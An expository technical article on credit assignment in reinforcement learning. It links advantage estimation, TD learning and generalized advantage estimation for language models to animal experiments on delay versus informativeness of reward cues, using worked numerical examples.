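# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning: timing of reward versus informativeness of feedback

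## What credit assignment is

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame for a later result. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A chess program that wins after forty moves receives only one piece of feedback, the win, but its training has to make some of those moves more likely in future and leave others alone. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each success. Feedback on those decisions varies in both when it arrives and how much it reveals, and the research literature often conflates the two.

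### Terms and the basic learning rule

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it is in a state, takes an action, moves to a new state and may receive a reward, which is a number. An episode is one sequence of these steps from start to end. The agent selects its actions using a policy, which Barto defines in *Reinforcement Learning* as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes those probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters.

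The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Some methods discount it: they multiply a reward that lies k steps ahead by γ to the power k, with γ slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the return to expect from it if the current policy continues. Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from there on. The advantage is the difference between them:

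$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. This comparison makes it a measure of credit. A move made in a won position may lead to a win but deserve no credit, because any other move would have won too. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a small task in which the first action alone settles the outcome. Every later action on a successful path is part of an optimal run, but none of them contributed to the success. They also warn that the field has no agreed definition of credit. They review about ten measures of an action's influence, including the advantage, and see a trade-off between how well a measure directs improvement and how easily an agent can learn it from experience.

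A policy gradient method turns credit into learning. It adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write that direction as

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, and the gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which a small change to the parameters makes the action more probable. The advantage multiplies this gradient, so actions that did better than average become more likely and actions that did worse become less likely. An action with zero advantage does not change the policy.

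Replacing the advantage with the total reward of the episode would not change the direction of the formula on average. Any amount that does not depend on the action cancels out, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to one and cannot all rise together. But the total reward makes the estimate noisier. Schulman and colleagues explain that it mixes the effect of one action with the effects of all the actions before and after it, so the noise grows as episodes get longer. The true advantage would bring the noise close to its minimum, but nobody knows the true advantage. A common remedy is to train a critic, a second model that estimates value, and to compute advantages from it. The critic's errors can then bias the gradient. Schulman and colleagues consider this bias worse than noise, because more samples overcome noise, while bias can leave the policy at a poor solution however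 many samples it gets.

### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities are its policy. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. The reward is zero at every token except the last, where it equals the score of the whole answer, and training applies no discount. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating values for language models, starts from the same assumptions.

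Text can also be divided into actions in other ways. *CPGD* (2025) describes both the token-level view and a response-level view, in which the complete answer is one action and the episode ends after a single step. The score then applies to the answer as a whole, so there is no credit to assign within it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) treats each turn as an action for models that act as agents, searching the web or running code between stretches of text. The environment then also adds randomness, since the next state depends on what the web page or program returns.

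This case differs from a board game in the length of its episodes. Zhang puts a typical answer at about 500 tokens for school arithmetic and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents run for 10 to 100 turns or more, and in one reported software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The whole episode receives a single score at the end. In Zhang's example, an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3 of a run that eventually fails. A method that assigns one score to the episode penalises that call exactly as much as the dozens of correct actions that followed. Learning a critic for every partial text would help, but Han and Hu note that this is often difficult, so many methods use the final score directly.

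### A four-step example

Suppose a model solves a word problem in four steps. It restates the problem, chooses between a sound and a flawed method, writes out the formula, and calculates. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the value of each state is the chance of reaching a correct answer from there.

The chance of success is 0.5 at the start and doesn't change after step 1. Step 2 raises it to 0.9 if the model chooses a sound method and lowers it to 0.1 if it chooses a flawed one. The current policy chooses each with equal probability. Step 3 doesn't change the chance of success, whatever the model writes. Step 4 determines whether the model succeeds.

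The environment has no randomness, and reward arrives only at the end. The advantage of each action is therefore the change in value it causes. This is also the prediction error, which is the change in expected return from one step to the next plus any reward received. In an environment with chance events, the advantage and the prediction error are equal only on average. Four kinds of run are possible.

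| Run | Share of runs | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound method, success | 45% | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Sound method, failure | 5% | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Flawed method, success | 5% | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Flawed method, failure | 45% | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Each row sums to the return minus the value at the start, which is 1 − 0.5 for a success and 0 − 0.5 for a failure. Schulman and colleagues derive this identity in general. The intermediate values cancel, so the advantages divide up exactly the difference between the actual return and the expected return.

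Suppose the policy chooses between two actions at step 2 and two at step 4, with a separate score for each action in each state and a softmax that converts scores to probabilities. We update it with one gradient step of size 1. After a success by the sound method, the probability of that method rises from 0.50 to about 0.60, while the probability of the correct calculation rises only from 0.90 to 0.902, so nearly all the learning happens at step 2. After a lucky success by the flawed method, the probability of that method falls from 0.50 to about 0.40, and the probability of the calculation that led to success rises from 0.10 to about 0.36. The last step deserves most of the credit in one run out of ten.

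Now take a rule that assigns credit only by closeness to the end of a successful run. Step 4, the final action, gets a credit of 1, and the credit halves with each step back, so step 3 gets 0.5, step 2 gets 0.25 and step 1 gets 0.125. Step 3, which did nothing, gets twice as much credit as step 2, which made success likely. Over many runs, the credit to step 3 cancels out because every action there does equally well. But the policy still learns the choice of method at step 2 with a quarter of the weight it gives to the calculation at step 4.

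A uniform rule avoids that handicap by giving every step of a run the return minus the average return, which is +0.5 throughout a success and −0.5 throughout a failure. The sound method then receives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average, which is its true advantage. In single runs, however, the rule still penalises the sound method when the calculation goes wrong and rewards the flawed one when it succeeds by luck. It also raises or lowers the probability of step 3's wording every time, although the wording doesn't affect the result. A 10,000-token answer may contain a handful of choices like step 2 and thousands of tokens like those in step 3.

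### Timing and informativeness

"Close in time" can refer to the time between a decision and the feedback about it, or between that feedback and the reward. For example, a grader who inspects the method right after step 2 gives feedback immediately after the decision but two steps before the reward.

For language models, delayed reward usually adds no waiting time, because training computes the update only after the answer is complete. A grade for step 2 can arrive an hour later and be just as useful, as long as it is labelled with that step. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, supply such labelled grades. Delay does harm when the signal has no label and the learning rule has to use a heuristic to assign credit. Many rules favor recent actions, for instance through eligibility traces, which keep a fading record of recent states and actions. As Pignatelli and colleagues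 describe, such rules reinforce actions near the goal even when only a much earlier action was responsible.

Informativeness is how much a signal reduces uncertainty, and for the four-step example one can measure it in bits of the outcome. The uncertainty about an event with probability p is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at either 0.9 or 0.1. Step 2 therefore resolves 0.53 bits of the outcome, step 4 resolves the remaining 0.47, and steps 1 and 3 resolve none. The earlier event tells more about whether the reward will come than the event right beside the reward.

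Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, make a general argument of this. The usual explanation for difficult credit assignment is that rewards are sparse, meaning zero at almost every step. They answer with a thought experiment: add the same constant to every reward. No step has zero reward any more, and the learner knows nothing new. In the four-step example a bonus of 1 per step turns returns of 1 and 0 into 5 and 4 and leaves every advantage unchanged. (This needs episodes of fixed length. Where an agent can prolong an episode, a bonus for every step pays it to do so.)

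The quantity that they put in place of sparsity is the mutual information between the action A and the return Z, given the state S:

$$I(A; Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(Z \mid s, a)\,\|\,p(Z \mid s)\big)\right]$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The whole expression measures how much, on average, knowing the policy's action shifts the distribution of returns. Arumugam and colleagues call a task information-sparse if this average is close to zero for every policy that training might start from. They also prove that the information in a complete run is the sum of the information each step adds beyond the steps before it, as the 0, 0.53, 0 and 0.47 bits above add up to 1.

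Their measure has limits as a guide to training. It has no sign, so step 2 resolves 0.53 bits whether the model chose well or badly, and only the advantage distinguishes the two. Arumugam and colleagues leave open how a learning algorithm should use the measure, and Pignatelli and colleagues found no experiments that support the per-action version as a practical measure of credit. The measure also depends on the current policy, so the most informative step changes during training. Once the model always picks the sound method, the chance of success is 0.9 from the start, step 2 resolves nothing, and step 4 resolves all 0.47 bits of remaining uncertainty. The choice of method still matters as much as before, but the model has nothing left to learn about it.

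Delay and lack of information can occur separately. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish tasks in which actions often affect the outcome, but only after a delay, from tasks in which actions rarely affect it. Picking up a key that opens a door much later is an example of delay. Exploration is a further difficulty because the agent must find a success before any rule can assign credit for it. A failure to learn may therefore come from exploration or from credit assignment.

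### What "shapes the policy most" can mean

The question is whether signals close to the reward shape the learned policy more than earlier signals that carry more information about whether the reward will come. The four-step example favors the earlier signal, by a small margin in bits and a large one in a typical successful run. Whether the same holds for animals, games and language models is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what is measured.

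Speed of learning is the number of runs training needs to reach a given success rate. The uniform rule is right on average, so in this case better credit from an accurate source would mainly reduce that number.

Final performance is the success rate at which training settles. With enough runs and exploration, a noisy but unbiased rule may reach the same final performance as a precise one. A signal that looks precise but is wrong may lead to lower final performance. For example, a grader who mistook the flawed method for the sound one would give a strong, prompt signal that trained the policy to use the flawed method.

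The behaviour acquired is what the policy does, and it can differ between two policies with equal success rates. For example, nothing written at step 3 affects the answer, so a reward for the final answer does not consistently favour any way of writing that step. If we add a small reward for a neat formula at step 3, the policy will learn to write neat formulas, but its share of correct answers will stay the same.

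## Animal experiments on closeness to reward and information, 1940s to 1980s

A rule that gives most credit to the last action before a reward resembles an older theory of how animals learn. In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a reward strengthens the response before it, and does so steadily less as the delay between them grows. The curve of this decline is called the delay-of-reinforcement gradient. Under this theory, a rat that presses a bar and waits half a minute for food should learn slowly, and the food should strengthen whatever the rat does while it waits, such as sniffing the wall, more than it strengthens the press.

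Animals do learn from rewards that arrive late, and the theory explained this with secondary reinforcers. A secondary reinforcer is a stimulus with no value of its own, such as a click or a light, that animals will work for because it has accompanied food. It can follow a response immediately even if the food comes later. On this view, a stimulus becomes a secondary reinforcer by occurring close in time to food.

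*Time and Associative Learning*, a 2010 review by Balsam, Drew and Gallistel, describes closeness in time as the principle that twentieth-century learning theorists shared, even where they disagreed about what the animal associated with what. The evidence came from Pavlovian conditioning, in which a cue such as a tone comes before food or a shock regardless of what the animal does. When experimenters lengthen the interval between cue and outcome, animals need more trials before they respond to the cue, and they often respond more weakly. Researchers found this with pecking, blinking, salivation and heart rate. These experiments measure what a cue comes to predict. Testing whether the cue can also strengthen an action requires a further experiment, in which the animal has to act to produce the cue.

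### Egger and Miller's overlapping stimuli

In 1962, Egger and Miller tested whether a stimulus becomes a secondary reinforcer because it occurs close to food or because it provides information about food. They hypothesized that the information is necessary, so a redundant stimulus should gain no strength however often it accompanies food.

Eighty-eight rats received 135 training trials with two overlapping stimuli. One stimulus came on first, the other joined it, and both ended together just before food arrived. For one group, food always followed the earlier stimulus, so the later one was redundant even though it started closer to the food. For another group, the earlier stimulus also appeared alone at other times, without food, so only the later stimulus reliably predicted food.

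The difference can be measured in bits of information about the outcome. If the earlier stimulus appeared alone as often as it appeared with the later one, its onset would leave the chance of food at 0.5, and the later stimulus would provide the remaining bit. In the redundant group, the later stimulus would provide no information about the outcome.

In the test, pressing a bar produced one of the stimuli, and the number of presses measured its strength as a secondary reinforcer. The rats pressed more for the earlier stimulus when the later one was redundant, but the later stimulus became a stronger reinforcer when it was informative.

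The later stimulus preceded food by the same interval in both groups, so closeness to food cannot explain why its strength differed. The rats' preference within the redundant group is weaker evidence, because the earlier stimulus also lasted longer.

Egger and Miller qualified their hypothesis a year later. To find out when reinforcement happens as an animal receives and eats its food, they presented a learned stimulus at different points in that sequence. An informative stimulus was again about as strong as one that had preceded food on its own. But they concluded that the distinction between informative and redundant cues may make sense only if both occur at comparable intervals before the reward.

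The two stimuli in the 1962 experiment started close together and ended at the same moment, so it tested the effect of information only between cues that were almost equally near the food. It cannot show whether an informative cue a minute before food would have a stronger effect than a redundant cue one second before it, or how much extra delay a given amount of information can offset.

A master's student at the University of Rhode Island attempted a more direct comparison in 1981, using 48 rats and three timings for a pair of stimuli. Half the rats received the stimuli close in time to food, and the other half received them at random times. After 210 presentations, each rat could press two levers, one for each stimulus. Almost all the pressing happened on the first of three test days. Among the rats trained with the stimuli close to food, only those given the timing that should have worked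 worst preferred the later stimulus. The results supported neither account adequately. The student suggested that the procedure may have been too insensitive, or that the rats may have learned the two stimuli as a pattern, which the test never presented.

### Blocking and contingency

Other experiments of the 1960s avoided the problem of unequal delays. The psychologist Leon Kamin first taught rats that a noise preceded a shock. He then presented the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. When he later tested the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it, while rats that had received only the combined trials did fear it. Kamin called the effect blocking. Both groups had the same delay between light and shock and the same number of pairings, but for the pretrained rats the noise already predicted the shock, so the light added no information.

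Robert Rescorla varied how much information a cue provided about the outcome without adding a second cue. He argued in 1967 that a proper control condition needs a cue that provides no information about the outcome at any time, and in 1968 he tested one. Rats heard two-minute noises and received shocks at random moments, at an average rate of 0.26 a minute (Gallistel, 2025, *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*). At that rate, about 40% of the noises contain at least one shock. One group received shocks only during the noise, while a control group received them at the same rate whether the noise was on or off.

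Noise and shock therefore coincided equally often in the two groups. Only the rats in the first group came to fear the noise. The control rats did learn to fear the experimental chamber, as Balsam and colleagues point out in their review. For these rats, the chamber predicted shock as well as the noise did, because shock was just as likely without the noise as with it.

These results show that pairing is not enough for learning, but they leave open whether it is necessary. In 1972, Rescorla and Allan Wagner gave pairing a role again by proposing that the amount of learning depends on the difference between the expected and actual outcomes. Temporal-difference learning and experiments on dopamine later developed this idea.

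### Informativeness as a ratio of times

Experiments in the 1970s measured how quickly pigeons learned to peck at a lit key that signalled food. Balsam and colleagues describe the results when the delay from light to food varied between 4 and 32 seconds. With a fixed pause of 48 seconds between trials, birds needed more trials to learn when the delay was longer, as Hull's gradient would suggest. But when the experimenters lengthened the pause in proportion to the delay, so that doubling the delay to 8 seconds also doubled the pause to 96 seconds, the number of trials stayed about the same. The speed of learning depended on the delay relative to the usual wait for food.

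Peter Balsam and Randy Gallistel made this ratio into a measure of informativeness. Let C be the average time from one reward to the next, and T the delay from the start of the cue to the reward. The informativeness of the cue is C/T, and its logarithm gives the information in bits:

$$I = \log_2 \frac{C}{T}$$

If food arrives every 60 seconds on average and the cue starts 10 seconds before it, the ratio is 6 and the cue carries 2.6 bits. The formula treats rewards as random in time, so a wait with mean C has an uncertainty of log₂ C plus a constant. The cue shortens the mean wait to T, and subtracting the new uncertainty from the old cancels the constant and leaves log₂(C/T). Gallistel gives the extreme case of an animal that spends six hours in a chamber, hears a noise, and receives a shock one second later. The ratio is 21,600 and the noise carries 14.4 bits, which may be why a single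 such experience can be enough for learning.

These bits measure uncertainty about when the next reward will come, whereas the bits in the four-step example measured uncertainty about whether it would come at all. Informativeness in this sense depends partly on timing, because T is part of the formula. Doubling the delay removes exactly one bit if C stays the same. A finding that informativeness predicts learning therefore shows that relative closeness matters more than closeness in seconds, not that closeness is irrelevant.

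The measure can also show how redundant a second cue is by giving the information it adds to the first. In a made-up version of Egger and Miller's arrangement, food comes every 60 seconds, the earlier stimulus starts 2 seconds before it and the later one starts 1 second before it. The earlier stimulus carries 4.9 bits. The later one halves the expected wait again and so adds 1 bit, or less if the animal can time the interval accurately. If the earlier stimulus also appears alone, once for every time it precedes food, the animal gets 4 seconds of that stimulus for each reward. The earlier stimulus then carries 3.9 bits and the later one adds 2.

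An older application of information theory to secondary reinforcers had failed. It measured how much a signal reduced uncertainty about which of several conditions was in force. By that measure, a signal that distinguishes a short wait from a long one should be equally attractive whether the short wait has a probability of 0.25 or 0.75, since the uncertainty is the same. Pigeons that could choose between signalled and unsignalled waits preferred the signals more strongly when the short wait was less likely. This fits the rival delay-reduction theory, in which a signal is stronger the more it shortens the expected time to food. If the waits are 10 and 50 seconds, the signal for the short one cuts the expected wait from 40 seconds to 10 when the short wait has a probability of 0.25, but only from 20 to 10 when the probability is 0.75.

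Shahan and Cunningham (2015), in *Conditioned reinforcement and information theory reconsidered*, argue that the information theory of conditioned reinforcement failed because researchers had measured the wrong uncertainty. When they calculated information from the expected time to reward, the theory's predictions resembled those of delay-reduction theory, and the earlier failures could be remedied. On this account, animals work for signals that food is near rather than for signals that only resolve uncertainty.

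### Tests of the ratio in rats

Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, tested the measure with rats that received food at random moments during silence and none while a tone played. The end of the tone was therefore the informative event, and its informativeness was the rate of food during silence divided by the average rate over the whole session. The researchers counted how many pellets each rat received before it searched for food reliably more often in silence than during the tone.

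One group heard tones and silences of 20 seconds each, and another heard tones and silences of 80 seconds each, so both had a ratio of 2. A third group, with 80-second tones and 20-second silences, had a ratio of 5. The two groups with a ratio of 2 learned at similar speeds although their intervals differed fourfold, and the group with a ratio of 5 learned faster. With 80-second tones, then, lengthening the silence from 20 to 80 seconds slowed learning. A theory based on pairing predicts the opposite, because each longer silence contains more food.

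Across all the Pavlovian arrangements, the number of pellets the rats needed before they learned was close to 255 divided by one less than the informativeness, or about 255 pellets for a ratio of 2 and 64 for a ratio of 5. When Balsam and colleagues doubled the average interval between rewards from 20 to 40 seconds but kept the ratio constant, the number of pellets needed did not change detectably. The final difference in responding did shrink, so time in seconds affected performance after learning even though it had no detectable effect on how fast the rats learned.

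The evidence from rodents had been mixed until then. Some experiments found that the ratio C/T predicted learning, some found that it had no effect, and several found that a longer delay reduced responding even when the ratio stayed constant. Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, suspected that these studies had not separated how soon an animal starts to respond from how much it responds in the end. They trained 176 rats in 14 groups for 42 daily sessions. A small light inside the feeder came on before food, and C/T ranged from 1.5 to 300. They chose the groups so that C and T varied almost independently.

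The ratio strongly predicted the number of trials before the rats started to respond, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.92 on logarithmic scales. The delay alone was not a significant predictor. Among rats with a ratio of 4.5 or more, 23% met the most lenient criterion for learning after one trial. The four groups with the highest ratios learned more slowly than the pigeon data would predict. Harris and Gallistel attribute this at least partly to not having taught the rats where to find food. In a separate experiment, untrained rats took a median of 39 seconds to reach their first pellet, and a delay of that size reduces a high ratio far more than a low one.

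After long training, the rate of responding during the light depended instead on the delay and had no relation to the ratio. It was about 22 times the rate of food during the light, which is 1/T.

Across two of their training schedules, rats should learn faster with the earlier, more informative light but respond more strongly with the light closer to food. In one schedule, the light came on 6 seconds before food on average and food came every 54 seconds, a ratio of 9. In the other, the light came on 36 seconds before food and food came every 1,296 seconds, a ratio of 36. The formula fitted to pigeons predicts about 37 trials before responding starts with the 6-second light and about 8 with the 36-second light. The final rates should be about 3.7 and 0.6 responses a second, respectively, counting only the time when the rat's head is outside the feeder.

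### The separate effect of delay

In most of these experiments, a longer delay also means less food per second of cue, so the effect on final responding could come from either. Austen and Sanderson (2019), in *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning*, tried to separate delay from rate in mice. Two cues each lasted 40 seconds and came with one pellet, so the rate of food was equal. The pellet came after 10 seconds of one cue and at the end of the other. The mice searched for food more often during the cue with the shorter delay, even though the researchers measured only the time before the pellet arrived.

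A companion experiment exposed a flaw in that result. When food came 10 seconds after either cue began, mice responded more to a 40-second cue than to a 10-second cue, although the longer cue had the lower rate of food. Austen and Sanderson suggest that closeness explains this, because the mice probably ate the pellet while the 40-second cue was still on but after the 10-second cue had ended. The same overlap between eating and the cue could have produced the difference between the two 40-second cues.

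They therefore ran a third experiment with 64 mice, in which every rewarded cue continued for at least 30 seconds after the food. The delay to food affected how much the mice responded, but the rate of food did not. A fourth experiment ruled out the possibility that the mice had failed to learn about the part of the cue after the food. Delay thus has its own effect on how much animals respond, which a measure based only on reward rates does not capture.

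However, an animal that responds weakly may still have learned. Balsam and colleagues describe an experiment in which rabbits heard a tone followed 700 milliseconds later by a mild shock near the eye. The experimenters stopped before the tone made the rabbits blink, then trained them with an interval of 200 milliseconds until they blinked reliably. When tested with long tones, the rabbits blinked at both 200 and 700 milliseconds, so they had learned the longer interval during the first phase.

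Very long delays can also change what an animal does. The same review describes experiments in which animals moved away from a signal for food if the delay between the signal and the food was long compared with the usual wait between feedings. An experimenter who counted only approaches would have recorded a failure to learn, although the animals were responding appropriately to a signal that food was far off.

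## Temporal-difference learning: passing credit backward, 1959 to 2026

While psychologists studied cues and delays in animals, computer scientists faced the problem of delayed rewards in game-playing programs. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that improved with practice. It scored each position with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces between the two sides, and looked a few moves ahead before choosing a move. It then adjusted the weights to bring the current position's score closer to the score found by looking ahead. Later positions could therefore correct the scores of earlier ones long before either side won. But the procedure did not tie the scores to winning, so a program could satisfy it by giving every position the same score, which would be useless for choosing moves. Samuel reduced this risk by fixing the weight on the difference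 in pieces.

In his 1961 article *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky posed the general problem of how a machine could divide the credit for a win among the decisions that led to it. He suggested rewarding partial goals and ordering the training problems by difficulty. Rewarding partial goals requires someone to know which ones lead to success. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the program instead learns from experience how promising each state is and uses changes in that estimate as feedback.

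*Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) traces one part of temporal-difference learning to Harry Klopf, who proposed in 1972 that a neuron stays eligible to learn for a short time after it reacts. Klopf's curve of eligibility rose before it fell. Researchers in the early 1980s simplified it to a jump followed by a decay. Richard Sutton's 1984 thesis stated the principle behind the simpler curve, that credit should decrease steadily toward zero as the time between an action and the reinforcement increases. This principle is close to Hull's gradient, but written as a rule for machines. Sutton's 1988 paper gave a general method for learning predictions from later predictions.

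### The prediction error and TD(0)

Suppose a forecaster predicts Saturday's weather on every day of the week. If Thursday's forecast gives a 50% chance of rain and Friday's gives 80%, Thursday's was probably too low, and the forecaster can correct the method behind it without waiting for Saturday. TD learning does the same with values. The prediction error at step t is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

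where r is the reward and V is now the critic's estimate, which may be wrong. The simplest method, TD(0), moves the estimate for the current state a fraction α of the way towards the better-informed figure:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Real rewards enter through r, which supplies the anchor that Samuel's procedure lacked.

In the earlier four-step word problem, every value now starts at 0.5, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. In the first run, the model chooses the sound method and succeeds. The only non-zero prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at step 4, and it raises the value of the state before step 4 to 0.75. If the second run follows the same steps, step 3 leads into this state, so step 3 has an error of 0.25 and the value of the state before it rises to 0.625. Step 2, the choice of method, gets its first non-zero error in the third run. Credit moves back one step per run, which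 is slow in a long episode.

### Eligibility traces and TD(λ)

Eligibility traces speed this up. Each state s has a trace z(s), a number that jumps when the agent visits the state and fades afterwards. At every step TD(λ) first updates the trace of every state:

$$z_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, z_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}[s = s_t]$$

The last term is 1 for the current state and 0 for all others. The method then adds α δ_t z_t(s) to each state's value, so the change is proportional to the state's trace. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly the traces fade. With λ = 0.5, the states before steps 1 to 4 have traces of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 when the first success arrives, so all four values rise in that run. With λ = 0, the method reduces to TD(0). With λ = 1, it updates each value as if the program had waited for the complete return and ignored the estimates in between.

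### Generalized advantage estimation

TD(λ) estimates the values of states. A policy gradient needs the advantages of actions, and Schulman and colleagues built their 2015 estimator for these in the same way:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

An action's credit is its own prediction error plus a share of each later error, and that share is multiplied by γλ for each step of delay. The table applies this to a successful run by the sound method, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, for two critics. One estimates a value of 0.5 for every state, and the other gives the true values.

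| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, critic stuck at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Credit, critic stuck at 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Prediction error, accurate critic | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Credit, accurate critic | 0.2125 | 0.425 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

With the stuck critic, the only prediction error occurs at the reward, so credit depends only on an action's closeness to it. With the accurate critic, the prediction error occurs at step 2, which gets more than four times the credit of step 4. The formula and λ are the same in both cases. Credit decays with the distance between an action and a prediction error, which can occur wherever the critic's estimate changes. The critic's accuracy therefore determines whether credit depends on closeness to the reward or on information.

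Even with the accurate critic, step 1 gets a credit of 0.2125 though it did nothing, because half of step 2's credit carries over to the step before it. Runs that use the flawed method give step 1 the opposite credit, so the effect cancels on average and adds only noise.

### Bias and variance

The choice of λ trades bias in the average credit against variance from run to run. One example is the credit for choosing the sound method at step 2, whose true advantage is 0.4. A third critic ranks the methods the wrong way round, giving 0.3 to states after the sound method and 0.7 to states after the flawed one.

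| Average credit for the sound method | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate critic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Critic stuck at 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Critic that prefers the flawed method | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation, any of the three | 0 | 0.075 | 0.3 |

At λ = 1 the critic's mistakes cancel and the average is correct in every row, but individual runs also vary with chance in the calculation at step 4. At λ = 0 that variation disappears and the policy depends entirely on the critic. With the third critic, training favours the flawed method until λ exceeds about 0.58. In practice the critic also learns, so its mistakes may shrink before they do lasting damage.

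Schulman and colleagues point out that λ below 1 causes bias only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas a discount γ below 1 causes bias even with a perfect critic, since it leaves out an action's late effects. In their experiments with simulated robots, the best λ was usually between 0.9 and 0.99, and λ = 0 led to excessive bias and poor performance. For a four-legged robot, they got the best results with λ = 0.96 and γ = 0.995. Their product is about 0.955, so the weights fade over roughly 22 steps, or 0.22 seconds of simulated time, while an episode could last 20 seconds. Information about later effects had to reach the policy mainly through the critic. With the same decay, the final reward would have almost no direct effect on the start of a chain of thought thousands of tokens long.

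### A defence of recency

Daley and colleagues argue that fading weights help the critic become accurate. They prove that if a method updates each state's value by a weighted sum of the prediction errors after it, the estimates converge to the true values as long as the weights (apart from discounting) never increase with time. The proof covers the basic case, in which the program stores a separate value for each state and learns about the policy it is following.

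They also show that the estimates can otherwise grow without limit. Their counterexample has two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. At each step the agent stays where it is with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6. The update for a state ignores the immediate prediction error and uses only the next one, with a discount of 0.9. Suppose the estimates are 1 and −1. After a visit to the first state, the next error usually comes from the second, whose estimate is too low. That error is positive, so it raises the first state's estimate, which is already too high. Each full update of both states increases the gap between the estimates by about 21%.

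The shape of the decay matters less. On a chain of 19 states with a reward of −1 at one end and +1 at the other, Daley and colleagues compared weights that decayed smoothly with weights that fell in steps, holding the expected speed of convergence equal. The stepped weights did slightly better at large learning rates. Cutting the weights off after 10 or 20 steps did worse, which suggests that the long tail is the useful part.

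Their result supports recency as a way to learn values, but it doesn't show that recent actions usually cause rewards. Daley and colleagues accept that when every action takes effect after the same known delay, a curve that peaks at that delay, like Klopf's, should in principle assign credit better. They conclude that such a curve doesn't fit the present form of TD learning. The condition they prove is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so methods that mildly violate it can still converge.

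### Why a redundant cue earns no credit

The prediction error explains the animal results that pairing alone could not. In Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 model, the expected outcome is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. If a noise already fully predicts a shock, the error at the shock is zero, so a light added to the noise gains no strength, an effect called blocking.

TD learning adds the order of events within a trial, which is needed to model the overlapping stimuli in Egger and Miller's 1962 experiment. The earlier stimulus has weight w₁ and the later one w₂, so the predicted value is w₁ while the first is on alone and w₁ + w₂ once both are on. Food is worth 1, γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first pairing raises both weights equally. From then on, the onset of the later stimulus raises the prediction by w₂, and this error increases w₁ because only the earlier stimulus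 was on just before. Soon w₁ + w₂ exceeds 1, and the negative error at the food lowers both weights. The later stimulus's weight peaks at about 0.37 after nine or ten trials and then declines towards zero, while w₁ approaches 1. By trial 135, the number of trials the rats received, w₂ is almost zero.

If the earlier stimulus appears alone, without food, as often as it appears with the later one, both weights settle at 0.5. The later stimulus keeps half the value because it now signals a change in the chance of food.

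With discounting, a cue's value again depends on how close it is to food. If γ = 0.98 per second, food is worth 0.98 one second ahead and 0.30 a minute ahead. A fully redundant stimulus in the last second would then mark a large rise in value merely because food is near. On this account, the informative cue has a clear advantage only if the two cues start close together, as they did in 1962. The discount rate determines how much delay the informative cue can have before it loses that advantage.

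### Dopamine as a prediction error

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that the brain uses a temporal-difference (TD) error. Schultz had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to expect juice after a cue. At first the neurons fired more when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the cue and no longer reacted to the juice. If no juice came, their firing fell below its usual rate at the time the juice was due. The TD error likewise is positive at an unexpected reward, moves to the earliest reliable predictor with learning, and is negative when an expected reward is missing.

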